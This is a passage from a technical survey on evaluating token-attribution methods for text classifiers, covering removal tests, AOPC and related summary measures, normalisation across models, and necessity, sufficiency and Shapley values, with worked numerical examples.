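Leave-one-out scores measure the effect of removing each token from the full text, so they are exact for the first removal. They become less reliable as more tokens are removed, because the effect of removing a token can depend on which others remain.

Gradients are quicker to compute, but the gradient for one token is a vector with as many numbers as the token's embedding, so it has to be condensed into one score. Hase and colleagues add up the numbers. Zhou and Shah use the vector's length, which is never negative and so can't separate words that support the prediction from words that oppose it. A gradient also describes the effect of a tiny change in the embedding, whereas removing a token is a large change. In Zhou and Shah's experiment, removing tokens in gradient order lowered confidence by 0.327 on average, much closer to the result for random order than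 to the result for leave-one-out. The close agreement with leave-one-out that Feng and colleagues found in 2018 evidently doesn't hold for every model and every way of condensing the gradient.

Integrated gradients deal with the large change by taking it in small steps. The method starts from a neutral baseline b, such as a row of mask tokens, moves in a straight line to the real embeddings x, and accumulates the gradient along the way:

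scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

Here i is one number in a token's embedding, and the token's score is the sum over all of those numbers. Unlike leave-one-out scores, these scores add up to a known total, the difference in confidence between the text and the baseline. In practice the integral is approximated, and Hase and colleagues used 498 forward and 498 backward passes per text to do this. The points along the line blend real words with mask tokens and don't correspond to any actual text.

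Attention weights require no extra runs, because the model computes them anyway. Attention rollout combines them across layers by multiplying the layers' attention matrices. But a weight measures only how much of a token's value vector goes into the mixture, and a large share of a very short vector contributes little. *Contribution Weights* (2026) therefore also accounts for the vectors' lengths and directions. The paper removed tokens from mathematics problems and measured how much this lowered the probability that several language models assigned to the text. Contribution weights predicted the effect of removal better than raw attention weights for every model and removal rate.

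LIME removes random sets of tokens and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to samples that resemble the original text. Each token's coefficient is its importance score. Because LIME tests each token with many different combinations of the others, it can detect that "superb" matters when "great" is missing. In Zhou and Shah's experiment, removing tokens in LIME's order lowered confidence by 0.682 on average, much more than leave-one-out's order did, but LIME needed many more runs.

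### How well relevance propagation tracks leave-one-out

Layer-wise relevance propagation is meant to approximate leave-one-out scores with a single backward pass. It starts with the classifier's output score and passes it back layer by layer to the tokens. At each layer, it divides each unit's share among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed, so the total stays the same throughout.

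Attention makes layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) difficult because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the text, the attention weights and the value vectors. AttnLRP, a version from 2024, splits the relevance equally between them. CP-LRP, from 2022, treats the attention weights as fixed and passes all the relevance to the value vectors.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses simple arithmetic to show what can go wrong with equal splitting. For y = x₁x₂x₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, the output is 24. If the network multiplies x₁ by x₂ first, the relevance scores are 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies x₂ by x₃ first, they are 12, 6 and 6. Both networks compute the same function, and setting any input to zero lowers the output by 24 in each, so leave-one-out gives all three inputs equal scores.

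They then compared several methods with leave-one-out, using BERT models fine-tuned on SST sentences and IMDb reviews. For each text, they computed the correlation between a method's scores and the leave-one-out scores (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none), then averaged the correlations across texts. The last two columns summarise the classifier's output as tokens are removed from the IMDb reviews.

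| Ranking | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDb | Most important first (lower is better) | Least important first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.94 | 2.20 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | −3.02 | 3.73 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | −2.64 | 3.72 |
| attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 1.38 | 2.85 |
| integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 2.70 | 1.98 |

Relevance propagation is at best a moderate substitute for leave-one-out on single sentences and a weak one on whole reviews. Treating the attention weights as fixed helped most in BERT's middle and later layers.

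You et al. treat a token's leave-one-out score as its true importance, but their own removal results give reason to doubt this. On IMDb, both versions of relevance propagation beat leave-one-out by a wide margin in both directions. Long reviews usually make the same point several times, so removing one word at a time probably misses much of what matters. A ranking that correlates poorly with leave-one-out can therefore still be a good order for removing many tokens.

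Attention rollout was better than leave-one-out at finding words the classifier didn't need but worse at finding words it did, which is a good reason to test removing both the most important words first and the least important first. On IMDb, the classifier's output stayed higher when the words integrated gradients ranked most important were removed first than when those it ranked least important were, the opposite of what a useful ranking would produce.

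### Tests that favour their own kind of ranking

Researchers often use removal tests to decide which attribution method is best, assuming that a better ranking makes confidence fall faster. The comparison is partly circular if the test removes tokens in the same way as one of the methods. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, point out that a deletion test limited to one token is the same as leave-one-out. Zhou and Shah make the same point about a test that measures how often removing the top-ranked word changes the predicted class. With two classes, no ranking can beat leave-one-out on this test. In their experiment, removing the word ranked highest by leave-one-out changed the class in 26.4% of sentences, compared with 25.5% for LIME and 3.4% for a randomly chosen word.

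The bias persists when the test removes more words. In Pham and colleagues' comparison on SST-2, leave-one-out by deletion did better on the deletion test, and input marginalisation did better on the test that used BERT's replacements. The same reversal occurred on e-SNLI, where lower is again better. Leave-one-out scored 0.2506 on the deletion test against input marginalisation's 0.3912, and 0.3328 on the replacement test against 0.2816. It also occurred on SST-2 when RoBERTa was used in place of BERT.

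Ju and colleagues went further and made each of three methods win in turn. The third, HEDGE, scores a stretch of text by replacing everything else with padding tokens. Higher is better in this table:

| Test | Leave-one-out | Input marginalisation | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| delete the important words | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| replace them using BERT | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| pad the unimportant words | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

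Some researchers conclude that removal tests should no longer be used to compare attribution methods. That is right if the aim is to find out which method most accurately describes how the classifier works. For someone who only wants to know which words the classifier needs, the match between ranking and test is harmless, because both are about how much the classifier needs each word. Zhou and Shah argue that anyone who accepts the test as a measure of quality should search directly for the ranking that scores best on it.

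The circularity can be less obvious than in these examples. Han and colleagues produce many candidate rankings for each text by comparing the model's internal activations with those for texts of other classes. They then remove the top-ranked tokens of each candidate one by one, keep only the candidates that lower the probability most, and average them. The averaged ranking beats its closest competitors by a factor of 1.30 on the average fall in confidence, but it was built using a removal test and the competitors weren't. Similarly, *Contribution Weights* removes a token by setting its value vectors to zero, and contribution weights use those vectors while raw attention weights don't. This match between the measure and the removal method can't explain the whole advantage of contribution weights, because a simpler measure that also weights attention by the value vectors did less well.

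One partial remedy is to train a new classifier on texts without their top-ranked words and measure its accuracy. Pham and colleagues did this on SST-2. With 10% of the words deleted, accuracy was 74.59% when leave-one-out chose the words and 76.22% when input marginalisation did, a small but statistically significant advantage for leave-one-out. With 20% or 30% deleted, or with BERT filling the gaps, there was no significant difference. The clear differences between methods in the ordinary tests had mostly disappeared. The remedy is only partial because it measures the accuracy of a retrained classifier, not the one under study.

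### Searching for the best set of tokens

Instead of ranking tokens, Hase and colleagues searched directly for the set of a given size whose removal lowers confidence most, and for the set that best preserves the prediction when all other tokens are removed. They gave every method 1,000 forward and backward passes for each set size.

Parallel local search starts from ten random sets of tokens and repeatedly swaps tokens in and out, keeping a change only if it improves the result. Its baseline is random search, which tries many random sets and keeps the best. This is much stronger than the random baseline of an ordinary removal test, which uses a random set without searching for a better one.

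The table shows the fall in confidence, in percentage points, for BERT classifiers with ordinary training, averaged over removals of 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage, and Evidence Inference contains questions about the results of clinical trials. The questions always stayed in the input.

| Method | SNLI | BoolQ | Evidence Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
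| integrated gradients | 34.0 | 16.8 | 26.5 |
| LIME | 82.2 | 52.0 | 47.6 |
| random search | 87.4 | 55.8 | 42.8 |
| parallel local search | 88.0 | 72.8 | 56.3 |

Across six datasets, only parallel local search consistently beat random search. LIME beat random search on some of the longer texts when the aim was to lower confidence, but did worse in 9 of 10 comparisons on the five main datasets, by up to 21.5 points, when the aim was to preserve the prediction. On short SST-2 sentences, where checking every possible set was feasible, the optimum was 56.29 points. Parallel local search reached 56.28, random search 56.11 and LIME 52.42, so even random search comes close to the optimum on texts this short.

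LIME compares better with search methods when computation is limited, because one LIME ranking covers every set size, while a search must be rerun for each. With 1,000 passes to share among the four sizes, the search methods still won 15 of 24 comparisons against LIME and lost 8. Searches also don't produce a removal order. The best pair of tokens might not include the best single token, so the sets for different sizes may not form one sequence.

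These results limit what anyone can conclude from a curve drawn with an arbitrary ranking. On BoolQ, the same classifiers lost 17 points of confidence when integrated gradients selected the tokens and 73 when the search did. The integrated gradients ranking had missed tokens that the classifiers depended on, so the 17-point figure alone could wrongly suggest that they depend little on any small part of the passage. For a given removal operator, the largest possible fall in confidence at each number of tokens removed is therefore at least as large as the curve shows. A steep curve shows that removing those tokens lowers confidence, even if the ranking was poorly justified, but a shallow curve could be due to either the classifier or the ranking, and a recomputed order or a direct search is needed to tell which.

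## The confidence-drop curve and the numbers that summarise it

With a removal operator and a removal order chosen, drawing a confidence-drop curve is straightforward:

1. Run the classifier on the full text x, and note the predicted class and its probability f(x).
2. Remove the first token in the order and run the classifier again. Record the probability of the same class.
3. Remove the second token as well, then the third, and so on up to L tokens, recording the probability each time.
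4. Plot the probabilities against the number of tokens removed, or against the share removed if the texts differ in length.

This takes L runs of the classifier per text, plus the original run and any computation the ranking needed. Averaging the curves of many texts gives one curve for a dataset, and many researchers add the curve for a random order as a baseline. Comparing eight attribution methods on twelve models would produce 96 curves, so papers usually reduce each curve to one or two numbers. Several formulas are in use, and they can give very different impressions of the same curve.

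### The summary measures

In the formulas below, xₖ is the text after k removals and n is its length in tokens. S is a set of top-ranked tokens, x∖S is the text without them, and f(S) is the classifier's confidence when given only the tokens in S.

| Measure | Formula | A better ranking gives |
|---|---|---|
| AOPC | (1/L) Σₖ₌₁ᴸ [f(x) − f(xₖ)] | a higher value |
| comprehensiveness | f(x) − f(x∖S) | a higher value |
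| sufficiency | f(x) − f(S) | a lower value |
| deletion area | average height of the curve as tokens go, most important first | a lower value |
| insertion area | average height of the curve as tokens return, most important first | a higher value |
| log-odds change | ln[f(xₖ)/(1 − f(xₖ))] − ln[f(x)/(1 − f(x))] | a lower (more negative) value |
| flip point | smallest k/n at which the predicted class changes | a lower value |

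Samek, Binder and colleagues introduced the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) to test heatmaps for image classifiers. They replaced 9 × 9 pixel squares with random noise, starting with the most important, and averaged the fall in the classifier's score. They stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, because they were mainly interested in the highest-ranked squares.

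These forms of comprehensiveness and sufficiency come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the passages that justify each label. To turn a ranking into a set S, the benchmark takes as many top-ranked tokens as people marked on average in that dataset. Since this choice is somewhat arbitrary, *ERASER* also averages both measures over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

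Both measures can be negative. Comprehensiveness is negative if the classifier becomes more confident without the top-ranked tokens, which Tropeano and colleagues read as a sign that the attributions may be wrong. Negative sufficiency is less suspicious. In "a dull plot but superb acting", the classifier might well be more confident from "superb acting" alone than from the whole review, because "dull" counts against the prediction.

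*RISE* (2018), a paper on explaining image classifiers, proposed the deletion and insertion areas. Its insertion test starts with a heavily blurred image and restores the most important pixels first. For text, the natural equivalent is to start with every token masked and put the tokens back.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that AOPC, the average fall in confidence, equals the original confidence minus the deletion area. The two measures therefore rank attribution methods identically on any one text, provided both use the same steps and weights.

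The insertion curve is the least-important-first removal curve in reverse. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area. *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) measures the area between the least-important-first and most-important-first curves. Using one removal operator throughout would make these two scores equal.

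In practice, deletion and insertion often use different operators. *RISE* sets deleted pixels to a constant value but starts insertion from a blurred image. A plain background is a bad starting point for insertion because the classifier can classify a restored oval region as a balloon. Blurring works badly for deletion because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred region contained.

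### A curve that turns back up

Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) give an example in *Robust Infidelity* of how much a summary can leave out. A classifier trained on SST-2 rates the excerpt "The beautiful images and solemn words" positive with 99.1% confidence. They ranked the words by integrated gradients and removed them in order, first by replacing them with the unknown token (which they call masking) and then by deleting them.

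| Words removed so far | Confidence, masking | Confidence, deletion |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| beautiful | 97.6% | 98.6% |
| beautiful, images | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| beautiful, images, solemn | 71.7% | 88.0% |
| beautiful, images, solemn, The | 86.0% | 94.2% |
| beautiful, images, solemn, The, and | 94.8% | 94.6% |

Confidence is lowest after three removals and then climbs. When only "words" is left, it is almost as high as it was at the start. The predicted class never changes.

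With masking, the drops in confidence from 99.1% are 1.5, 2.7, 27.4, 13.1 and 4.3 points, so the AOPC over five steps is 49.0/5 = 9.8 points. With deletion, the drops are 0.5, 2.7, 11.1, 4.9 and 4.5 points, so the AOPC is 23.7/5 = 4.7 points. Masking scores about twice as high as deletion solely because of the removal operator, since the words and their order are the same.

An AOPC of 9.8 does not show the low point or the recovery. A curve that fell to 89.3% after the first word was removed and then stayed flat would have the same AOPC, but "beautiful" would then account for the whole effect.

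Comprehensiveness depends heavily on how many words count as top-ranked. With masking, it is 1.5 points for one word, 27.4 for three and 4.3 for five. A reader who saw only the five-word figure would conclude that these words hardly matter, even though masking three of them has a much larger effect.

Sufficiency is even more misleading here. Integrated gradients ranked "words" last of the six, yet the classifier's confidence is 94.6% when it is given only that word. The sufficiency of "words" is therefore 4.5 points, which is an excellent score. The classifier probably tends to predict "positive" when it has little text, in which case many uninformative words would also score well.

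Log-odds give more weight to the early removals than confidence does. Masking "beautiful" lowers confidence by 1.5 points, about a twentieth of the largest fall, but it lowers the log-odds by 1.00, over a quarter of the largest fall (3.77). The operators are also closer together in log-odds, with an average fall of 2.17 for masking and 1.66 for deletion.

The excerpt has no flip point. Crothers and colleagues score classifiers by "fidelity", which is 1 minus the average flip point, and a text whose class never changes gets the maximum penalty. The excerpt therefore gets the same penalty as it would if the classifier's confidence had stayed at 99.1% throughout.

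Texts whose prediction never flips are common enough to distort averages. On SST-2, the BERT classifier's fidelity was 49.1%, so the average flip point was about 51%. But 35% of the texts never flipped. If these count as 100%, the other texts flipped after about 24% of their tokens were removed, on average. The 51% average describes neither group, so papers should separately report the share of texts that never flip.

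Late flips were reported as early as 2019, when *Is Attention Interpretable?* removed attention weights in order of importance and found that many models changed their decision only after a large fraction were gone. Some of those models spread their attention over hundreds of tokens. The flip point can also vary greatly depending on how the tokens are ranked. In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), adding task-specific information to one attention-based score lowered the average flip point on the ADR dataset from 77% of the tokens to 34%.

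### Different formulas under the same name

Two papers may mean different things by AOPC. The table applies four published conventions to the excerpt. In the third row, shares are rounded up to whole words, so 1%, 5% and 10% all mean one word.

| What the paper would report as AOPC | Masking | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| five steps, sum divided by 5 | 9.8 | 4.7 |
| five steps, sum divided by 6 | 8.2 | 4.0 |
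| top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, sum divided by 6 | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| top 50% only | 27.4 | 11.1 |

Samek and colleagues divide by L + 1 because they count the unaltered image as a step, with a fall of zero. Crothers and colleagues leave that step out of the sum but still divide by L + 1, which gives the same result. *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* divides by the number of removals, L. Dividing by L + 1 instead of L changes the score by a sixth when L is 5 and by 1% when L is 100. It doesn't change how methods rank as long as they all get the same number of steps.

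The choice of steps matters more. *ERASER* never removes more than half the text, so its average is unaffected by any later rise in the curve. In this example, half the text is three words, which is where the recovery starts. *Explaining Neural Network Predictions on Sentence Pairs via Learning Word-Group Masks* (2021) removes up to ten words from every text, which is half of a 20-word sentence but 5% of a 200-word review.

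If every token is removed, the length of the text affects the AOPC in a different way. Suppose that confidence falls by 0.9 once the five most important words are gone, and doesn't change before or after that. In a 20-word text the fall is present at 16 of the 20 steps, so the AOPC is 0.72. In a 200-word text it is present at 196 of the 200 steps, so the AOPC is 0.88, even though the prediction depends on five words in both cases.

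Some papers use the name AOPC for a single point on the curve. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (2020), which introduced the HEDGE method, defines AOPC as the average fall in confidence after removing the top k% of words, which is comprehensiveness at one value of k. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (2022) does the same but reports results both for deleting the words and for replacing them with padding tokens, since the two can differ.

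*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) tests a safety filter that labels prompts as unsafe and marks the phrases responsible. The paper deletes the first marked phrase, the first two, the first three, and all of them, and averages the drops in confidence over these four settings rather than over tokens or shares. If a prompt has only one marked phrase, all four settings delete the same text.

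"Log-odds" has a similar problem. The HEDGE paper and *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) use the name for

ln[f(xₖ)/f(x)]

which is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, with no odds in it. After three masked words, this gives −0.32 for the excerpt, while the actual change in log-odds is −3.77. The ratio also does little to undo the softmax's compression of confident predictions, which is the main reason for using log-odds in the first place.

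If the curve tracks a raw output instead of a probability, the output's sign matters. *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026) studies transformers that classify recordings of brain activity with a single logit, positive for one class and negative for the other. When the logit is negative, removing the most positive evidence first pushes it further from zero and makes the model look more certain. The paper therefore removes the most negative evidence first in those cases.

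Finally, some papers alter the curve before summarising it. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which tests attributions for models that process both images and text, rescales each deletion curve so that it starts at 1 and ends at 0. It then replaces every point with the lowest value so far, which forces the curve to fall:

rₖ = minⱼ≤ₖ [f(xⱼ) − f(x_K)] / [f(x) − f(x_K)]

Here x_K is the fully altered input. The formula is meant to keep the values between 0 and 1, but this works only if the curve never dips below its endpoint. If the masked excerpt's fifth step is treated as the end, the endpoint is 94.8% and the third step becomes (71.7 − 94.8)/(99.1 − 94.8) = −5.4. The running minimum then holds the curve at −5.4 and hides the recovery, so the unaltered curve is needed to see what the classifier did.

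### When comprehensiveness and sufficiency disagree

Shanklin and colleagues use a model with four features to prove that the tokens necessary for a prediction need not be the same as those sufficient to produce it. The version below divides their scores by 20 to give probabilities. Confidence is 1.00 with all four features present.

| Features kept | Confidence |
|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 0.35 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.25 |
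| 3 and 4 | 0.30 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.05 |

Suppose one explanation selects features 2 and 3, and another selects features 3 and 4. Removing 2 and 3 leaves 1 and 4, so the first explanation has a comprehensiveness of 1.00 − 0.25 = 0.75. Its sufficiency is 1.00 − 0.35 = 0.65. Removing 3 and 4 leaves 1 and 2, so the second explanation has a comprehensiveness of 0.95 and a sufficiency of 0.70. The second explanation is better on comprehensiveness, where higher is better, but worse on sufficiency, where lower is better.

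The model is ordinary, and adding a feature never lowers its confidence. Feature 1 has the largest leave-one-out score, 0.60 against 0.15 for the next largest, but neither explanation includes it.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also disagree on real classifiers. In *ERASER*'s results for e-SNLI, attention scores did slightly better than random scores on comprehensiveness (0.105 against 0.081) but clearly worse on sufficiency (0.583 against 0.487).

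Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither measure is correct in general, because the right test depends on what the explanation claims. That seems right. For token reliance, the relevant measure is comprehensiveness, because the question is what happens to the prediction when the token is removed. A token can be sufficient without being needed, for instance if another word in the text would lead to the same prediction.

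### Why the scores of two models are not comparable

Researchers often compare summary scores across classifiers and conclude that the model with the higher comprehensiveness is easier to explain. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, use four toy models to show what is wrong with this. Each takes four features that are either present (1) or absent (0), and each outputs 1.0 when all four are present:

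- f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄
- f₂ = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄
- f₃ = 0.7(x₁ OR x₂) + 0.3(x₃ OR x₄)
- f₄ = 0.7(x₁ AND x₂) + 0.3(x₃ AND x₄)

Edin and colleagues call the average fall in confidence over all removals "comprehensiveness" when the most important features are removed first, and "sufficiency" when the least important are removed first.

In the two linear models, the weights are the correct attributions, so they give the correct removal order, which for f₁ is x₄, x₂, x₁, x₃. Removing x₄ lowers the output by 0.4. Removing x₂ as well brings the total drop to 0.7, and removing x₁ and then x₃ brings it to 0.9 and then 1.0. The average of these four drops is (0.4 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0)/4 = 0.75.

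For f₂ the correct order is x₃, x₄, x₂, x₁, and the falls are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.90. Both sets of attributions are perfect, but f₂ scores higher because it puts most of its weight on one feature. That might be desirable in a model, but it has nothing to do with the accuracy of the explanation.

Features in f₃ and f₄ work in combination, so they have no weights to read off, and Edin and colleagues searched all 24 removal orders for the highest and lowest averages. In f₃, the OR model, the first removal never has any effect because the other member of the pair is still there. Removing x₁ and x₂ first gives the highest average, 0.60, from falls of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0.

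In f₄, the AND model, removing either member of a pair lowers the confidence as much as removing both. Removing x₁ lowers it by 0.7, and then removing x₃ lowers it by the remaining 0.3. The cumulative drops are 0.7, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0, and their average is 0.925.

The lowest averages follow in the same way. The table gives one order that reaches each limit, although some limits have several.

| Model | Highest average fall | Order | Lowest average fall | Order |
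|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ (spread weights) | 0.75 | x₄, x₂, x₁, x₃ | 0.50 | x₃, x₁, x₂, x₄ |
| f₂ (one large weight) | 0.90 | x₃, x₄, x₂, x₁ | 0.35 | x₁, x₂, x₄, x₃ |
| f₃ (OR) | 0.60 | x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | 0.325 | x₁, x₃, x₄, x₂ |
| f₄ (AND) | 0.925 | x₁, x₃, x₂, x₄ | 0.65 | x₃, x₄, x₁, x₂ |

The worst possible ranking for the AND model scores 0.65, which is higher than the best possible ranking for the OR model, so comparing raw scores across the two models would rate the worst explanation above the best one.

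Text has both kinds of structure. The review with three adjectives, "great, superb and beautiful", resembles the OR model. Negation is closer to the AND model, because the favourable reading of "not bad" depends on both words.

### Rescaling between the limits

The remedy that Edin and colleagues propose is to place each score between the lowest and highest values that any removal order could reach for that model and text:

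normalised AOPC = (score − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

This follows the paper's algorithm, which fits the positive scores the paper reports. The equation printed in the paper's text subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, which would give 0 for the best possible ranking and −1 for the worst.

With the correct attributions, f₁ and f₂ now both score 1. Normalisation also distinguishes between imperfect rankings that have the same average. Swapping the two most important features in f₁ gives an average of 0.725, and so does removing x₂ first in f₂, where it is only the third most important feature. The normalised scores are (0.725 − 0.50)/0.25 = 0.90 for f₁ and (0.725 − 0.35)/0.55 = 0.68 for f₂. The lower score reflects the more serious mistake in the f₂ ranking.

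The abbreviation "NAOPC" has already caused some confusion. It usually means the normalised score, but *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the average drop across deletion steps and does not mention limits.

Finding the limits takes the most computation. Edin and colleagues try every removal order only for texts of up to 12 tokens. For longer texts, they run beam search once for the upper limit and once for the lower. Beam search builds orders one token at a time and keeps only the B most promising partial orders at each stage. With B = 1, it is the greedy removal described earlier.

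They tested the method with twelve publicly available classifiers built on BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and GPT-2, and eight attribution methods. The texts came from SST-2, IMDb, Yelp reviews, AG News and SNLI. They removed tokens by replacing them with the mask token or, for GPT-2, the end-of-sequence token.

On 339 Yelp reviews short enough to search exhaustively, the upper limit on comprehensiveness was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDb and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 is therefore close to the best possible for the first model but poor for the second. The limits also varied from text to text within each model, so even an average over one dataset mixes scores with different ranges.

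Edin and colleagues then checked whether normalising changes who wins. They ranked the models for each attribution method, and the attribution methods for each model, before and after normalisation. The table gives the Kendall correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the order stays the same and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. These are the results for the longer texts:

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
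|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDb | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Rankings of attribution methods within a model mostly stay the same, so earlier comparisons of methods on a single classifier are largely unaffected by this problem. Rankings of models are much less stable, particularly on sufficiency and on AG News. On SNLI, however, the ranking of models on sufficiency didn't change at all, although the paper describes the pattern as consistent across all datasets. The effect on comprehensiveness was also fairly small on the three sentiment datasets.

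Normalisation made more difference on short texts. Edin and colleagues suspect this is because long texts contain many words the model ignores, so most removals change nothing and the scores cluster near the ends of the scale regardless of the model.

Edin and colleagues found eleven papers at leading conferences that compare unnormalised scores across models, and argue that the papers' conclusions need checking. One of them is Hase and colleagues' 2021 paper, although its comparison of search methods with LIME isn't affected because every method explained the same classifiers. Edin and colleagues recommend normalising even when two models differ only in their random starting point. They expect flip points to have the same weakness, since a model that relies on fewer words will usually change its answer sooner.

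Finding the limits by beam search takes considerable but often manageable computation, about B × n² runs of the classifier for a beam of size B and a text of n tokens. A beam of 5 was enough on four of the five datasets. With that beam, BERT on a data-centre GPU took about a minute for a text of 100 tokens and about ten minutes for one of 512. AG News needed a beam of 1,000, even though its median text has only 37 words. By the same formula, a text of that length needs about 1.4 million runs. This may be because several words have to be removed together before the prediction changes, and a narrow beam discards those combinations too early. Once found, the limits can be stored and reused for every attribution method.

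Large differences between models remain after normalisation. On the longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method, DecompX, had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model trained on IMDb and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model trained on the same data. The limits can't explain this gap, because normalisation already adjusts for them. Edin and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that attribution methods rely on simplifying assumptions, for instance that words act independently, and that these fit some models worse than others.

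## What a fall in confidence shows about reliance on a token

A prediction can rely on a token because the token is necessary (confidence falls without it) or because it is sufficient (confidence stays high when it is the only token left). Leave-one-out scores measure only necessity.

*Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) uses the sentence "I hate women" to explain why the difference between necessity and sufficiency matters. A good hate-speech classifier should need the word "women" to flag this sentence, because "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech. But the word shouldn't be sufficient, because many harmless sentences mention women.

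A word's necessity score measures how often the prediction changes when the word is replaced together with random sets of other words. Its sufficiency score measures how often the prediction stays the same when the word is kept and random sets of the other words are replaced. A version of GPT-2 trained on harmless posts generates the replacements, so that they rarely add hateful content.

Six BERT classifiers were scored on openly hateful sentences about women or Muslims. They were trained on three datasets, named after their creators, to detect either hate speech or abuse in general. The last column shows how often each classifier flagged neutral or friendly sentences about the same group.

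| Classifier and word | Necessity | Sufficiency | Harmless mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta (hate), "women" | 0.82 | 0.29 | 2% |
| Founta (hate), "Muslims" | 0.89 | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta (abuse), "Muslims" | 0.65 | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson (abuse), "Muslims" | 0.83 | 0.41 | 22% |

The sufficiency scores show the first classifier's bias against sentences that mention Muslims. A test that only removed the two words would have missed this bias, because both words are about equally necessary to the classifier's prediction.

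Low necessity suggests a different error, flagging abuse regardless of its target. The Founta abuse classifier had the lowest necessity scores for both words and flagged 37% of rude remarks about objects such as cauliflower. This link is weaker, though, because the Davidson hate classifier had almost as low a score for "women" (0.58, against 0.54) but flagged only 2% of those remarks.

### Words that overlap and words that work together

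Removing one token at a time gives misleading results when words affect the prediction in combination. The table gives invented values for the classifier's confidence in the label "positive" on two short reviews, "a touching and moving film" and "the film is not bad".

| Words kept, along with the rest of the review | "touching", "moving" | "not", "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| both | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| only the first | 0.95 | 0.30 |
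| only the second | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| neither | 0.30 | 0.55 |

In the first review, removing either adjective alone doesn't change the confidence, so each has a leave-one-out score of zero. Removing both lowers confidence by 0.65 and changes the label to "negative". The original label therefore depends on at least one of the adjectives being present, though neither is necessary on its own.

In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (2010), Štrumbelj and Kononenko describe the same problem with the logical expression "1 OR 1" and count one of Kononenko's own methods, from 2008, among those that fail on it.

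Their solution is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's payoff among its members. Applied to text, it averages a token's effect over all subsets of the other tokens:

φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here N is the set of n tokens and v(S) is the confidence when only the tokens in S are present. Equivalently, one can start with no tokens, add them one at a time in every possible order, and average the change in confidence from adding each token across those orders.

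With the rest of the review held fixed, the two adjectives can be added in only two orders. If "touching" is added first, it raises confidence by 0.65 and "moving" then adds nothing. In the other order, "moving" raises confidence by 0.65 and "touching" adds nothing. Each adjective therefore raises confidence by an average of 0.325.

Shapley values are the only scores that meet four conditions. The scores add up to the total change in the output, tokens with identical effects get equal scores, a token that never has an effect gets a score of zero, and the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each model.

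The number of subsets doubles with every extra token, so Štrumbelj and Kononenko estimate the average from a random sample of orders. The best-known version today is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

A Shapley value is a token's share of the credit for a prediction. It doesn't measure how much confidence would fall if someone removed only that token, and no single removal from the first review lowers confidence by 0.325. The leave-one-out score of zero correctly shows that the prediction would stay the same without the word.

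The single number can also fail to distinguish necessity from sufficiency. Balkır and colleagues tested two abuse classifiers whose SHAP scores for "Muslims" were nearly the same, 0.39 for Founta and 0.37 for Davidson. Yet one classifier flagged 78% of harmless mentions and the other flagged 22%.

Redundancy is common in real text. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) gives the example of a Wikipedia comment with two insults, only one of which the annotators marked. Removing the marked insult lowered a classifier's confidence by 0.001, although that insult alone was enough to preserve the prediction.

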